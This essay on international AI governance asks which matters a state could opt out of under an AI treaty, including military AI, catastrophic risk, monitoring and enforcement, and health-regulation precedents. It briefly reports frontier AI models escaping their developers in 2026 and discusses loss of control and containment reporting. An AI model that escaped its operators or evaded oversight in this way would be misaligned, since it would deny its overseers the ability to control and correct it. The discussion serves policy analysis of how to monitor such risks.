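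Critics mostly object to the security exemption, which Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls a "blanket exemption". Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at ECNL, told SecurityWeek that the text was "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that she doubted anyone could enforce it. She added that in tense times a government can define almost anything as national security. The Convention has no tribunal to reject a far-fetched security claim, since parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

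Generous exemptions have not brought quick acceptance either. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), joining the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, among others. To enter into force, the Convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. By late October 2026, more than two years after the signing ceremony, only the EU, which is not a member state, had ratified it, so the treaty was not in force.

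### Nine policy areas and four factors

The exemptions in these two texts reflect what governments refused to give up. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) instead examines which parts of AI policy are worth the effort of international cooperation. It judges nine areas by four factors.

The AI authority's treaty would call cross-border externalities "spillover". Regulatory arbitrage happens when a company moves to a country with laxer rules. Uneven governance capacity means some governments lack the staff or expertise to regulate AI themselves. Interoperability is the ability of national rules to work together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that incompatible standards can split markets or make safety measures less effective.

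Dennis and colleagues found strong benefits from international governance in five of the areas:

- oversight of compute providers, the companies that supply processing power
- content provenance, which means showing where a picture or text came from
- model evaluations
- incident monitoring
- risk management protocols

The benefits of internationalisation were lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance (records of where training data came from), AI chip distribution and bias reduction. *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the partner organizations, concludes that governments should handle these four matters nationally or with less internationalisation.

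This result fits an opt-out fairly well. Three of the strong areas (compute providers, evaluations and incidents) are what a monitor of frontier AI would want to track, and a state could keep control of privacy and bias. But the framework measures what states gain by cooperating, whereas whether to allow an opt-out depends on how much others are harmed if one state stays out. If a state refuses to label AI-made pictures, its neighbours are worse off but in little danger. By contrast, common rules on selling chips may bring mixed benefits, but a monitor that does not know where the chips are will struggle to find the large training runs.

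Spillover and arbitrage should therefore count more heavily against an opt-out than a shortage of experts or incompatible standards, because they harm people outside the state. A state with too few experts needs help, but it bears the consequences if it refuses. Incompatible standards mainly hurt the exporters of the state that chose them. The article *AI regulation* treats arbitrage as a game in which companies change their strategies to evade one government's rules and other governments adjust their own. An opt-out starts this process if it lets a company relocate and keep selling the same product worldwide.

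There is also a case for leaving national rules alone where neither factor applies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists costs of coordination, including lost sovereignty, slow negotiations and fewer chances for countries to try different rules and compare the results. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge found that different institutions can achieve similar outcomes, so effective governance does not require identical laws.

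### Sorting twelve matters

No government has proposed the sorting below. It gives most weight to spillover and arbitrage, and applies the capability test to individual systems. In every category, a dangerous model stays under monitoring, whoever uses it. If a Ruritanian court drafts its rulings with a frontier model, the international authority has no say over the rulings, but the model must still be reported.

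| Matter | Status | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Excludable | A bad ruling mainly harms the parties, who can appeal |
| Schools | Excludable | Local pupils and parents live with the results |
| Welfare | Excludable | Claimants and taxpayers are residents |
| Labour | Excludable | Rules on hiring and dismissal apply to local employers |
| Privacy | Excludable | Other states can refuse to send personal data there |
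| Policing | Excludable | Most of those affected are local, and human rights law still applies |
| Speech | Excludable on conditions | The state helps trace covert AI campaigns aimed at people abroad |
| Elections | Excludable on conditions | The state helps investigate interference run from its territory |
| Liability | Excludable on conditions | Victims abroad can still recover damages from its companies |
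| Military systems | Excludable on conditions | The state reports on the containment of frontier models and warns of escapes |
| Biological design tools | Not excludable | A pathogen made with such a tool could spread anywhere |
| Large training runs | Not excludable | The resulting model could cause catastrophic harm in any country |

An opt-out for speech and elections needs conditions because a campaign run from Ruritania can target voters elsewhere. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes a global network for tracing AI-generated content, with shared databases, and joint investigations modeled on the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. A shared tracing database would be useful against a troll farm, but also against a dissident who posts satirical videos under a false name. The conditions should probably require Ruritania only to answer requests about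 particular covert operations. Ruritania could then set its own rules on deepfakes in its elections, and would not have to hand over a comedian who mocks a foreign president.

A state could set its own liability rules for AI accidents at home if it enforced foreign judgments for damage done abroad. Without that condition, Ruritania might attract AI companies by promising that nobody can sue them, and people hurt by their products in other countries would have no remedy. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention already requires its parties to enforce many of each other's civil judgments. It excludes defamation and privacy, on which legal systems differ sharply, and an AI treaty would be wise to do the same.

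Biological design tools are AI models that propose new proteins, genetic sequences or other biological parts, mostly for medicine. Many are far smaller than frontier language models, so a rule based on computing power alone would miss them. Only those that could help somebody make or improve a pathogen need reporting. A state could exclude the rest, such as a model that designs enzymes for washing powder. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI*, top scientists from the United States and China agree that "red lines" for AI should include assistance with weapon development.

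Treaty proposals usually focus on large training runs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes rigorous oversight above a compute threshold, with audits of the models and of the developers' security. It would also let a network of AI safety institutes pause a project if the risks were unacceptable. If a state opted out, the threshold and the duty to report would still apply there, but the network could not pause projects.

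### Military AI

Governments want to keep their freedom in military AI more than in any other matter in the table. Both European texts exclude it, and even ambitious plans for international rules often cover only civilian AI. Without some military exclusion, the treaty would probably lose every major power. Chatham House judges that rivalry between the United States and China makes enforceable AI agreements "politically untenable for both countries at present".

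Yet a defence ministry may hold a more dangerous model than any company sells, perhaps one built to break into foreign networks. Such a model would be designed to run without misuse filters, and AISI's July exercise gave some idea of how capable agents behave with those filters off. Secrecy also keeps outside researchers from finding the model's faults.

A complete exclusion would also be easy to exploit. If the Ruritanian company signed a contract with the defence ministry, the authority could no longer monitor the data centre outside the capital. Military and commercial AI already overlap a great deal. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) asks how governments can be sure that nobody is conducting secret and unsafe frontier training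 runs. They could not be sure if labelling a run as defence work were enough to exempt it from monitoring.

The capability test does not suit weapons, because they are designed to do serious harm abroad. Applied literally, the test would make every missile's guidance software reportable, which no army would accept. The treaty has to distinguish harm that a government intends from unintended harm.

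Intended harm is a matter for the law of war and arms control. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, a copy of the passage that explains the EU's military exemption, calls public international law the "more appropriate" framework for military AI. This is fair for weapons. States that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they use it, and governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014. That work is slow, but an AI authority that took over drones and missiles would face the same disputes.

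The same argument is much weaker when a model escapes its operators or somebody steals it. The law of war regulates how armies fight and has no rules on how securely a ministry must store a model's weights. The government that built the model doesn't want to lose control of it either, so its interests overlap with its neighbours' here.

The authority mainly wants to know what a commercial model can do. For a military hacking model, that is the information a state most needs to keep secret, and a report that the model could shut down a neighbour's power grid would read as a threat. Ruritania could report on containment instead. It would disclose that a training run above a certain size had taken place, which security standard protected the weights, and whether the model had ever acted outside the networks its operators allowed. It would also promise to warn other states at once if the model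 escaped or was stolen. The model's targets, missions and performance would stay secret.

Nuclear safeguards include a similar arrangement. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard agreement for states without nuclear weapons, a state may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use that the treaty permits, such as fuelling a submarine. It must tell the agency, promise not to make weapons from the material, and keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of what it has withdrawn. The agency cannot veto the submarine and receives no classified information about it. Inspections resume once the material returns to peaceful use.

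But for decades no state used this clause, so nobody knows how well it works. Australia and Brazil, which both want nuclear-powered submarines, have since opened talks with the agency about it. The clause also doesn't apply to the five recognized nuclear powers, which choose which civilian sites to open to inspectors. If the AI treaty followed that example, it would exempt the states with the most capable military models. Software is also harder to account for than uranium. An inspector can weigh the uranium that comes back from a submarine, but a ministry can copy a model's weights in minutes before returning it.

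Rival states have agreed to warn each other of nuclear accidents under agreements that did not open weapons sites to inspectors. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. After the Chernobyl disaster, a 1986 convention required states to report reactor accidents with effects across borders. The convention made reporting nuclear weapons accidents voluntary, and all five nuclear powers said they would do so.

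Biology should be an exception to the military exclusion. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons, so its parties have no lawful military use for a model that designs them. Defence laboratories that study pathogens to make vaccines would ask for an exemption, but a virus that leaks from a vaccine project spreads just as far as one that leaks from a weapons project.

A duty to warn about escaped military models looks attainable, because a government may need foreign help to stop a model that has spread abroad. A duty to report large military training runs is possible, since satellites can already see very large data centres. The United States and China seem very unlikely to let outsiders check how securely they store military models. If the major powers accepted only the duty to warn, the authority would be unaware of some of the most dangerous systems until something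 went wrong, although that is already the case today.

### Jobs, power and rights

A state could freely exclude six of the twelve matters, and most people will encounter AI in those six. Tech Policy Press' *Minding the AI Power Gap* argues that AI will deepen inequality and injustice, and cites biased facial recognition from Brazil to China and the risk that low-wage workers will lose their jobs. Statewatch's *Automating Authority* describes how European police, border and criminal justice agencies want to use the new powers AI offers. An authority that ignored these issues could seem to have the wrong priorities.

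Job losses are a poor reason to limit the opt-out, because the usual remedies are taxes, benefits and training, none of which the authority would control. Some losses do cross borders. If American software replaces call-centre workers in Manila, the Philippines may suffer more than it would from many of the incidents the authority studies. But international law generally treats losing business to a foreign competitor as trade, not injury. If the treaty counted it as spillover, any government could demand reports on a rival's industry. The Philippines would have to seek compensation through trade and aid negotiations, where it has limited leverage.

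Concentration of power is a more serious problem. The case for an opt-out depends on Ruritanians being able to change their minds, dismiss their government and rejoin the common rules. A government that uses AI to watch its opponents, and to replace officials who might refuse an order, could take that choice away, and each of these uses would fall under a heading the state could exclude. Exclusions could expire after five years unless the legislature renewed them in a public vote. That would give an opposition party a date to organize around, but it would not stop a ruler who already controls the legislature.

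A clause that keeps a state's other rights obligations in force could use the wording of Article 21 of the Council of Europe's convention, which provides that nothing in the convention limits rights guaranteed by national law or other treaties. Such a clause would not close the existing gap in rights protection for people in states such as China and Russia.

### Poorer countries' freedom to develop

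The opposite complaint is that states could exclude too little, because countries that have barely begun to build AI would have to accept monitoring that rich countries designed. The immediate burden on these countries looks small, since almost all the duties on large training runs would fall on a handful of rich states and China. *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* (LaForge, 2024) reported that 101 of the 109 most important machine learning models came from the United States, western Europe or China, and that Nvidia held as much as 95% of the market for AI chips.

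Mandatory monitoring could reach more states over time. A university in Nairobi could afford a biological design tool long before it could afford a frontier model. If the treaty set a fixed threshold for training runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used, cheaper chips would gradually push ordinary national projects over it. Experts could raise the threshold as weaker models stopped being a danger, but the states at the frontier would supply most of the experts. India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it saw the treaty as discriminatory, even though Article IV promised members access to peaceful nuclear technology. An AI treaty without a comparable promise would offer even less.

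The opt-outs would protect choices that poorer governments care about, such as how to regulate data. According to the Bennett School, the African Union asserts data sovereignty to prevent "digital colonialism", while the Asia-Pacific forum APEC promotes data flows across borders to help trade. The School regards both as rational responses to different economies. If states could exclude privacy, neither group would have to adopt the other's policy.

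But an exclusion binds only the authority. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that many experts expect several overlapping institutions to cover particular uses and effects of AI. A government could exclude welfare and privacy from the authority's rules and then face similar rules as conditions of a loan or a trade agreement. Poorer countries are the least able to refuse those conditions, and the AI treaty could do little to help them.

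## Why catastrophic risk from AI could not be excluded

Ruritania's government might object to reporting on the data centre at all. The land, the company and the electricity are Ruritanian, and the authority has already agreed to leave the country's schools and police alone. The case for requiring reports anyway has four premises:

1. Some AI failures or misuses would harm every country, wherever they began.
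2. No country can shield itself from that harm alone.
3. A state that opts out bears only part of the harm it risks, so it will take too much risk.
4. Monitoring costs a state less freedom than regulation does.

The conclusion is that other states may require even a state that refuses regulation to accept monitoring. Because the premises are claims of fact, the argument also needs a moral principle, roughly that a state may not put outsiders in serious danger and refuse to tell them about it. The factual premises are much more controversial than this principle, which few governments would reject outright and which resembles the existing duty of states not to knowingly let their territory be used to harm other states.

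### The size of the risk

No AI system has caused a global catastrophe, so the claim that some failures would harm every country depends on forecasts. The AI model escapes of July 2026 are only weak evidence for that claim. OpenAI's models were loose on the internet for several days before the company noticed, according to Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, and Anthropic found escapes going back to April. Nobody had told OpenAI's models to escape, but the damage appears to have been limited.

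The most useful recent forecasts are in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, because they depend on how fast AI improves. In May and June 2026 the institute asked AI experts how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median answers were:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
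|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The slow scenario already looks out of date in mathematics. The mathematician Klainerman (2026) describes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* how OpenAI used AI in September 2026 to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

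Some other estimates are much higher. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Because the mean is so far above the median, a minority must have given very high numbers.

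*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. They gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business continued as usual. But a loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic, and one country could bear most of a loss that size. The survey is therefore good evidence that experts expect serious harm, but not that they expect it to affect everyone.

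Experts with the same information can also disagree widely. In an earlier project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

Despite AI's success in his own field, Klainerman doubts that an AI could keep improving itself at an accelerating rate, which is the mechanism behind most extinction forecasts. He argues that existing systems can improve parts of their own software, but nobody has shown a system that sustains the process without people. He compares this to trying to make life from ordinary chemicals, where chemists can produce many of the components but cannot get them to work together as a cell. He also doubts that a system trained to meet goals set by humans could come up with new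 concepts on the scale of calculus or general relativity.

This is a reason for lower estimates, but perhaps not for very low ones. The Center for AI Safety reported that more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 open letter warning that some companies may be close to fully automating AI research. The signatories know more than outsiders about their employers' unreleased models, although they could be wrong about what automation would lead to. Klainerman's argument also has little bearing on misuse, since a terrorist could do great harm with a model that never improves itself.

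Even a fairly low probability of catastrophe can justify monitoring. Ten percent of the world's population is more than 800 million people, so even the experts' lowest figure, 0.08% by 2030, amounts to more than 600,000 expected deaths. This calculation calls for some caution, because subjective probabilities of unprecedented events "are not measurements", as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* put it, and multiplying a guess by an enormous number can seem to justify almost anything. The calculation supports cheap precautions better than expensive ones. Monitoring could also help settle the disagreement, because if the sceptics are right, years of unalarming reports on large training runs would gradually strengthen their case.

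### Whether a country could protect itself

If Ruritania's neighbour bans the Ruritanian model, somebody in another country can still use it to attack the neighbour's hospitals. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even states that govern AI well remain exposed, because they share data flows, infrastructure and supply chains with states that don't. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers from around the world agree, concludes that coalitions are often better placed to address AI risks than single countries.

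Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan offer the best objection in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that people will misuse AI but think societies should invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their main example is software security, where automated tools that anyone can download have for years been far better than unaided humans at finding flaws. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems. For biology, the essay recommends measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. Such defences work regardless of who built the model, whereas restrictions on models may help for only a few months before rivals catch up.

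Others doubt that defence can keep up. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) are pessimistic because some technologies, such as biological weapons, appear much easier to use than to defend against. The Center for AI Safety notes that even if AI helped to design a vaccine against an engineered pathogen, many people would die before it was ready. Some defences also depend on other countries. Ruritania's neighbour can screen every DNA order its own suppliers receive, but that won't help if a supplier elsewhere fills orders without screening them.

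The resilience argument is stronger for software than for biology, but it is a weak argument against monitoring in both fields, because defenders need to know what threats to expect. Kapoor and Narayanan want early warning systems, and they say that evaluating models before release could give defenders more time. They were discussing voluntary evaluations in the United States, so they might well oppose a mandatory international duty. But they mainly object to restrictions on what companies may release, and a duty to report does not restrict releases.

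### Weakest links

A public good, in economics, is something that benefits people whether or not they helped to pay for it. The usual assumption is that contributions add up, as when each factory's cut in emissions makes the air a little cleaner. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished two other possibilities. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the individual contributions and X is the amount that everybody enjoys, then:

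- Summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + …
- Weakest link: X = the smallest of the contributions
- Best shot: X = the largest of the contributions

On a low island where each farmer maintains a stretch of the sea wall, safety is a weakest-link good, because the least careful farmer's stretch determines how safe everyone is from flooding. A vaccine formula, by contrast, is a best-shot good, because only one laboratory needs to succeed.

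The economist Scott Barrett applied these ideas to states in a chapter of *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), by the International Task Force on Global Public Goods. He classed defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good, because a pathogen released in any country would threaten all the others. Each country gets only a fraction of the global benefit of its prevention and cannot rely on the others to stop an attack. Barrett therefore expected countries to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines.

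A calculation with purely illustrative numbers shows how this might apply to AI. If ten states each have a constant, independent 0.1% chance per year of causing a global catastrophe, the probability of getting through 20 years without one is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%, so the chance of a catastrophe is about 18%. If nine of the states cut their risk to zero and Ruritania does nothing, the chance of a catastrophe over the same period falls to 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%.

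Small risks from different states roughly add up, so this is not strictly a weakest-link good. The nine careful states removed almost nine-tenths of the danger, whereas under the weakest-link rule their efforts would have achieved nothing without Ruritania's. But however much the nine spend, they cannot get the chance of catastrophe over 20 years below 2%, and it rises if risky projects move to Ruritania. If the least careful companies all moved there and raised its yearly risk to 1%, the 20-year chance would be back at about 18%.

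### Why a state might take too much risk

Suppose a catastrophe would cost the world $100 trillion, of which Ruritania would bear 0.5%. Removing a 0.1% yearly risk is then worth $100 billion a year to the world but only $500 million to Ruritania. If the necessary safety measures cost $1 billion a year, a government that counts only its own losses will skip them, even though the world would gain a hundred times what they cost.

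By the same calculation, a large country would have good reason to pay for the measures. The United States has about a quarter of the world economy and might bear a quarter of the loss, so the measures would be worth $25 billion a year to it. The premise about partial harm therefore fits small states better than the large ones where most frontier developers are based.

Another objection is theoretical. Hirshleifer found that people neglect weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods. If everyone else maintains the sea wall, a farmer who neglects his section floods his own field along with the rest, and nobody can do his share for him. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed in the laboratory that people rely on others' efforts least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. By this reasoning,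 Ruritania should become more careful once the other nine states have done their part, because it would be responsible for any remaining catastrophe.

But a good incentive is not always enough. Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link good, meaning that success depended on the country that did least, and its benefits were more than 400 times its costs. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, explains why, in theory, countries would do their own part and help others. Yet some countries lacked the capacity to eliminate the disease, others were slow to pay for help, and the campaign very nearly failed. Uncertainty makes cooperation even harder. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, had groups contribute towards a threshold without knowing exactly where it lay. This uncertainty was especially damaging under the weakest-link rule, because the others could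 not make up for one low contributor. AI developers are in a similar position, since nobody knows how much caution is enough.

Competition is probably the main reason a large state would take too much risk. The Next Web described the leading AI companies as trapped, because each believes that stopping alone would give the lead to whichever competitor worries least. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports that many researchers expect the same pressure between states. The premise is therefore true in a modified form. A small state may take risks whose losses would fall on others, while a large one may see the danger clearly and still not slow down, for fear of falling behind.

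### Whether every state needs to be covered

Two countries have most of the frontier capability, whereas the worked example gives ten states equal risks. As of May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China had 15%, according to the research group Epoch AI. A chart by Poleg, updated in August 2026, shows the two countries with nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies produced 30, according to The Next Web (2026). An authority that monitored both countries thoroughly and ignored everyone else would miss very little today.

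It might miss much more in a few years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. The world's computing power has grown 3.3-fold per year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI (2026). Its report also describes an open model that gets results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks, with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. If capable models keep getting smaller and chips more plentiful, countries that have no frontier developers today could quickly gain some.

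The duty to report should therefore apply to every member from the start, with a capability test to determine which members have anything to report. Most states would have nothing to declare for years, so including them would impose little burden. Governments are also more likely to accept the duty before they have an AI industry to protect.

The objection also implies that if one or two states account for most of the danger, an arrangement that leaves them out achieves little, even if it covers the 190 others. Universal coverage is useful mainly as a supplement to monitoring the United States and China.

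### The cost of being watched

Monitoring can expose military and commercial secrets. Scher and colleagues, who propose a treaty to halt work on superintelligence, list leaks of sensitive information among its drawbacks. An inspector in the Ruritanian data centre might learn how the company trains its models, which is worth a great deal to competitors, or notice that the intelligence service rents part of the building.

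Monitoring can restrict a state's freedom more than regulation does. A rule that companies must label AI-made pictures hardly restricts Ruritania, and most governments would find it easier to accept than a foreign inspector. But the fair comparison is between monitoring an activity and regulating the same activity. To enforce a limit on training runs, an authority has to know about them, so enforced regulation includes monitoring and adds orders to it. The exception is a rule that a state polices itself, with no outside checks. A government that cares more about secrecy than about freedom of action might prefer such a rule, but other states would have to trust Ruritania's claim that it was complying.

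Kapoor and Narayanan provide a useful way to judge how drastic a measure is. An intervention is more extraordinary if it:

- restricts activity because of harms that have not yet happened
- burdens companies for what other people do with their products
- bypasses normal democratic procedures

Mandatory monitoring clearly does the first of these things and, to a limited extent, the second, since a company has to write reports but may still sell its model. It need not do the third if each member's legislature approves the treaty. The essay warns more about escalation, in which every advance in AI becomes a reason for further controls, and calls on people who favour controls to say in advance where they would stop. A treaty could set that limit by listing the facts a state must report and stating that the authority may not forbid a release.

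These points support a weaker premise than the original. Monitoring an activity restricts freedom less than enforcing regulations on it, but the restriction is small only if the authority collects a few well-chosen facts, such as the size of a training run and how well the company protects the model's weights.

### Loss of control, biological weapons and cyberattacks

The argument is stronger for some kinds of catastrophe than for others. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues its own goals and people can no longer correct or stop it. In the worst case, this would harm every country. This is the danger whose likelihood is most disputed, and the one that Klainerman's objections address. Partial harm does little to explain why a government would run this risk, because the state that built the system would suffer with everyone else. A government would run it because it misjudged the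 danger or feared a rival. If ten governments assess the same risky project and nine refuse it, the tenth may still go ahead, so the outcome depends on whichever government most underestimates the danger. Monitoring is relatively practical for this danger because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips, as Scher and colleagues point out.

The premise that every country would be harmed holds for AI-assisted biological weapons only if the pathogen spreads from person to person. Anthrax could kill many people in one city, but it would not cause a pandemic. Closing borders might delay a contagious pathogen but probably would not keep it out. Partial harm matters more here, since a small state could host a company that sells a risky design tool worldwide and bear very little of the expected damage.

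The current risk may be modest. According to the Center for AI Safety, the biosecurity group SecureBio examined a recent model, Claude Opus 4.6, and judged the risk that it would substantially enable a catastrophe with known chemical or biological weapons to be "very low but not negligible". For novel weapons, it judged the risk to be low, but with substantial uncertainty. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which no chatbot supplies. The claim that monitoring restricts freedom only slightly is weakest for biology. Because a dangerous design tool can be small, a monitor would have to question many universities and drug companies, most of them harmless.

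Large cyberattacks are the most likely of the three to cause serious damage soon. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. But a disaster of that size would usually be confined to a few countries, and governments can do much to protect themselves by repairing software, keeping backups and disconnecting vital systems. Partial harm is a much bigger problem for cyberattacks than for loss of control, because a state whose hackers attack foreigners may suffer no harm itself and may even approve of the attacks.

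A cyberattack belongs in the mandatory domain only if it could disable many countries at once, perhaps through software that they all use. The authority would already be monitoring the most capable hacking models because they might escape, so excluding smaller attacks would change little about which models a state has to report. Mainly, the state would not have to explain what its own hackers do with those models, and no major power would explain that anyway.

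### From watching to stopping

Even perfect monitoring would not reduce a risk unless somebody acted on the information. If every government knew that Ruritania had a 0.1% yearly risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance over 20 years would still be about 2%. Ruritania might take more care because others were watching, or its neighbours might improve their defences. Monitoring could also make a joint slowdown possible. The employees' July letter argued that no single company or country can easily slow down alone, and that a collective agreement would need a way for everyone to check that the others were complying.

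All of these responses are voluntary. If Ruritania reads the warnings and carries on, the four premises do not give anyone the right to stop it. The premise about freedom counts against stopping it, because that premise justifies monitoring on the ground that monitoring restricts a state's freedom only a little, and an order to shut down a model restricts it a great deal.

Barnett and Scher call the technical, legal and institutional means of halting AI development an "Off Switch". They think it should be uncontroversial that humanity ought to have one, but they treat whether to use it as a separate decision, on which they acknowledge there may be no consensus. Monitoring would be an essential part of the Off Switch, which also includes the capacity to enforce restrictions.

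An argument for stopping Ruritania needs a further premise, for example that some dangers are so grave and well established that other states may override a refusal. Scher and colleagues accept something like this. They consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and note that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Kapoor and Narayanan would probably reject the premise, since they expect such powers to keep growing while rivals catch up anyway.

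Even those who accept the added premise need to know when a danger is well established, which current safety tests often cannot show. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites an argument by Righetti that a model which fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer hard questions about viruses but be unable to help a beginner make one. An alarming test result is therefore a good reason to demand more information from Ruritania, but a much weaker reason to shut down its data centre.

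## Pandemics, asteroids and climate as mandatory domains

A new disease could start in a Ruritanian market as easily as a dangerous model could escape from the data centre, and the country's coal plants already help to warm the planet. States have jointly monitored epidemics, asteroids and climate change for years, so there is a record of what happens when one of them refuses to take part. How much a refusal matters depends on what information only that state can supply, what other countries lose when it leaves, and whether members have to act on a danger or only report it.

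### How the health regulations work

The International Health Regulations set the rules for reporting outbreaks. The World Health Organization (WHO) administers them, and they have 197 parties. WHO's members rewrote them in 2005, after the SARS epidemic, to cover any event that could spread disease across borders, whatever its origin, so they would apply to a virus designed with an AI model.

Suppose a hospital in Ruritania admits nine people with a pneumonia that its laboratory cannot identify. The regulations then work as follows:

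1. Ruritania's health officials assess the event, and they should be able to do so within 48 hours. They ask whether its impact is serious, whether it is unusual, whether the disease could well spread abroad, and whether other countries are likely to restrict travel or trade.
2. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, Article 6 requires Ruritania to notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. It must then keep sending details, such as laboratory results and the number of deaths.
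3. If Ruritania stays silent, Article 9 allows WHO to use other sources, such as newspapers and doctors. Other states must also tell WHO, within 24 hours if practicable, when infected travellers or contaminated goods reveal a danger abroad.
4. Under Article 10, WHO asks Ruritania to verify what it has heard. Ruritania has 24 hours to reply and to hand over the information it has. WHO also offers to help investigate, and Ruritania may decline.
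5. WHO's director-general decides whether to declare an international emergency, after consulting Ruritania and a committee of experts. Ruritania can argue against a declaration but cannot veto it.

The 24-hour deadline in Article 6 starts only when the state has finished its own assessment, so a government that doesn't want to report an outbreak can take a long time to assess it. In Britain, a government protocol also requires the health department to sign off the notification first.

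WHO's main response to a state that refuses its help is to tell other countries what it knows. WHO's members slightly strengthened this response when they amended the rules in 2024. The old text said that WHO "may" share the information, and the new text says that it "should" when the risk is large enough (European Commission, *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2024). Nobody fines a state that breaks the rules. A new committee oversees how states carry them out, but its terms describe it as "non-punitive", and a state faces arbitration only if it has consented.

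The International Health Regulations mostly require Ruritania to monitor for outbreaks. It has to maintain laboratories and surveillance good enough to notice one, which can be a heavy expense for a poor country. But the regulations define WHO's recommendations during an emergency as "non-binding advice", so Ruritania decides whether to close schools or require masks.

Even a duty that only involves information can harm the country that complies. In November 2021, scientists in South Africa identified the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus and quickly announced it. Dozens of countries responded by banning flights from southern Africa. A government that remembers this may be slower to report the next variant.

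In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu virus samples to WHO after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that most Indonesians would probably never get. The International Health Regulations require states to share public health information but do not clearly require them to share the virus itself. In 2011 WHO's members agreed to link the sharing of flu viruses with access to vaccines. They were still negotiating a broader version for other pathogens in March 2026, according to KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026). Poorer states may likewise see mandatory monitoring under an AI treaty as a bad bargain unless they get some of the protection that their information makes possible.

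### Rejecting the 2024 amendments

Amendments to the International Health Regulations bind every party that does not reject them, whereas most treaties bind only the states that ratify them. A state has ten months from the official notice to reject an amendment, and the amendment takes effect for everyone else after twelve. A state that rejects it remains bound by the older version.

A state can also reject part of an amendment. This counts as a reservation, which must be compatible with the purpose of the regulations. If a third of the other states object and the state does not withdraw the reservation, the World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members vote, can refuse it by a majority.

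Switzerland's reservation to the 2024 amendments closely resembles Ruritania's opt-out. The amendments require states to be able to address misinformation during an outbreak. Switzerland excluded that duty, citing freedom of expression under its constitution, but accepted the duties to detect and report disease, which correspond to monitoring under the AI treaty.

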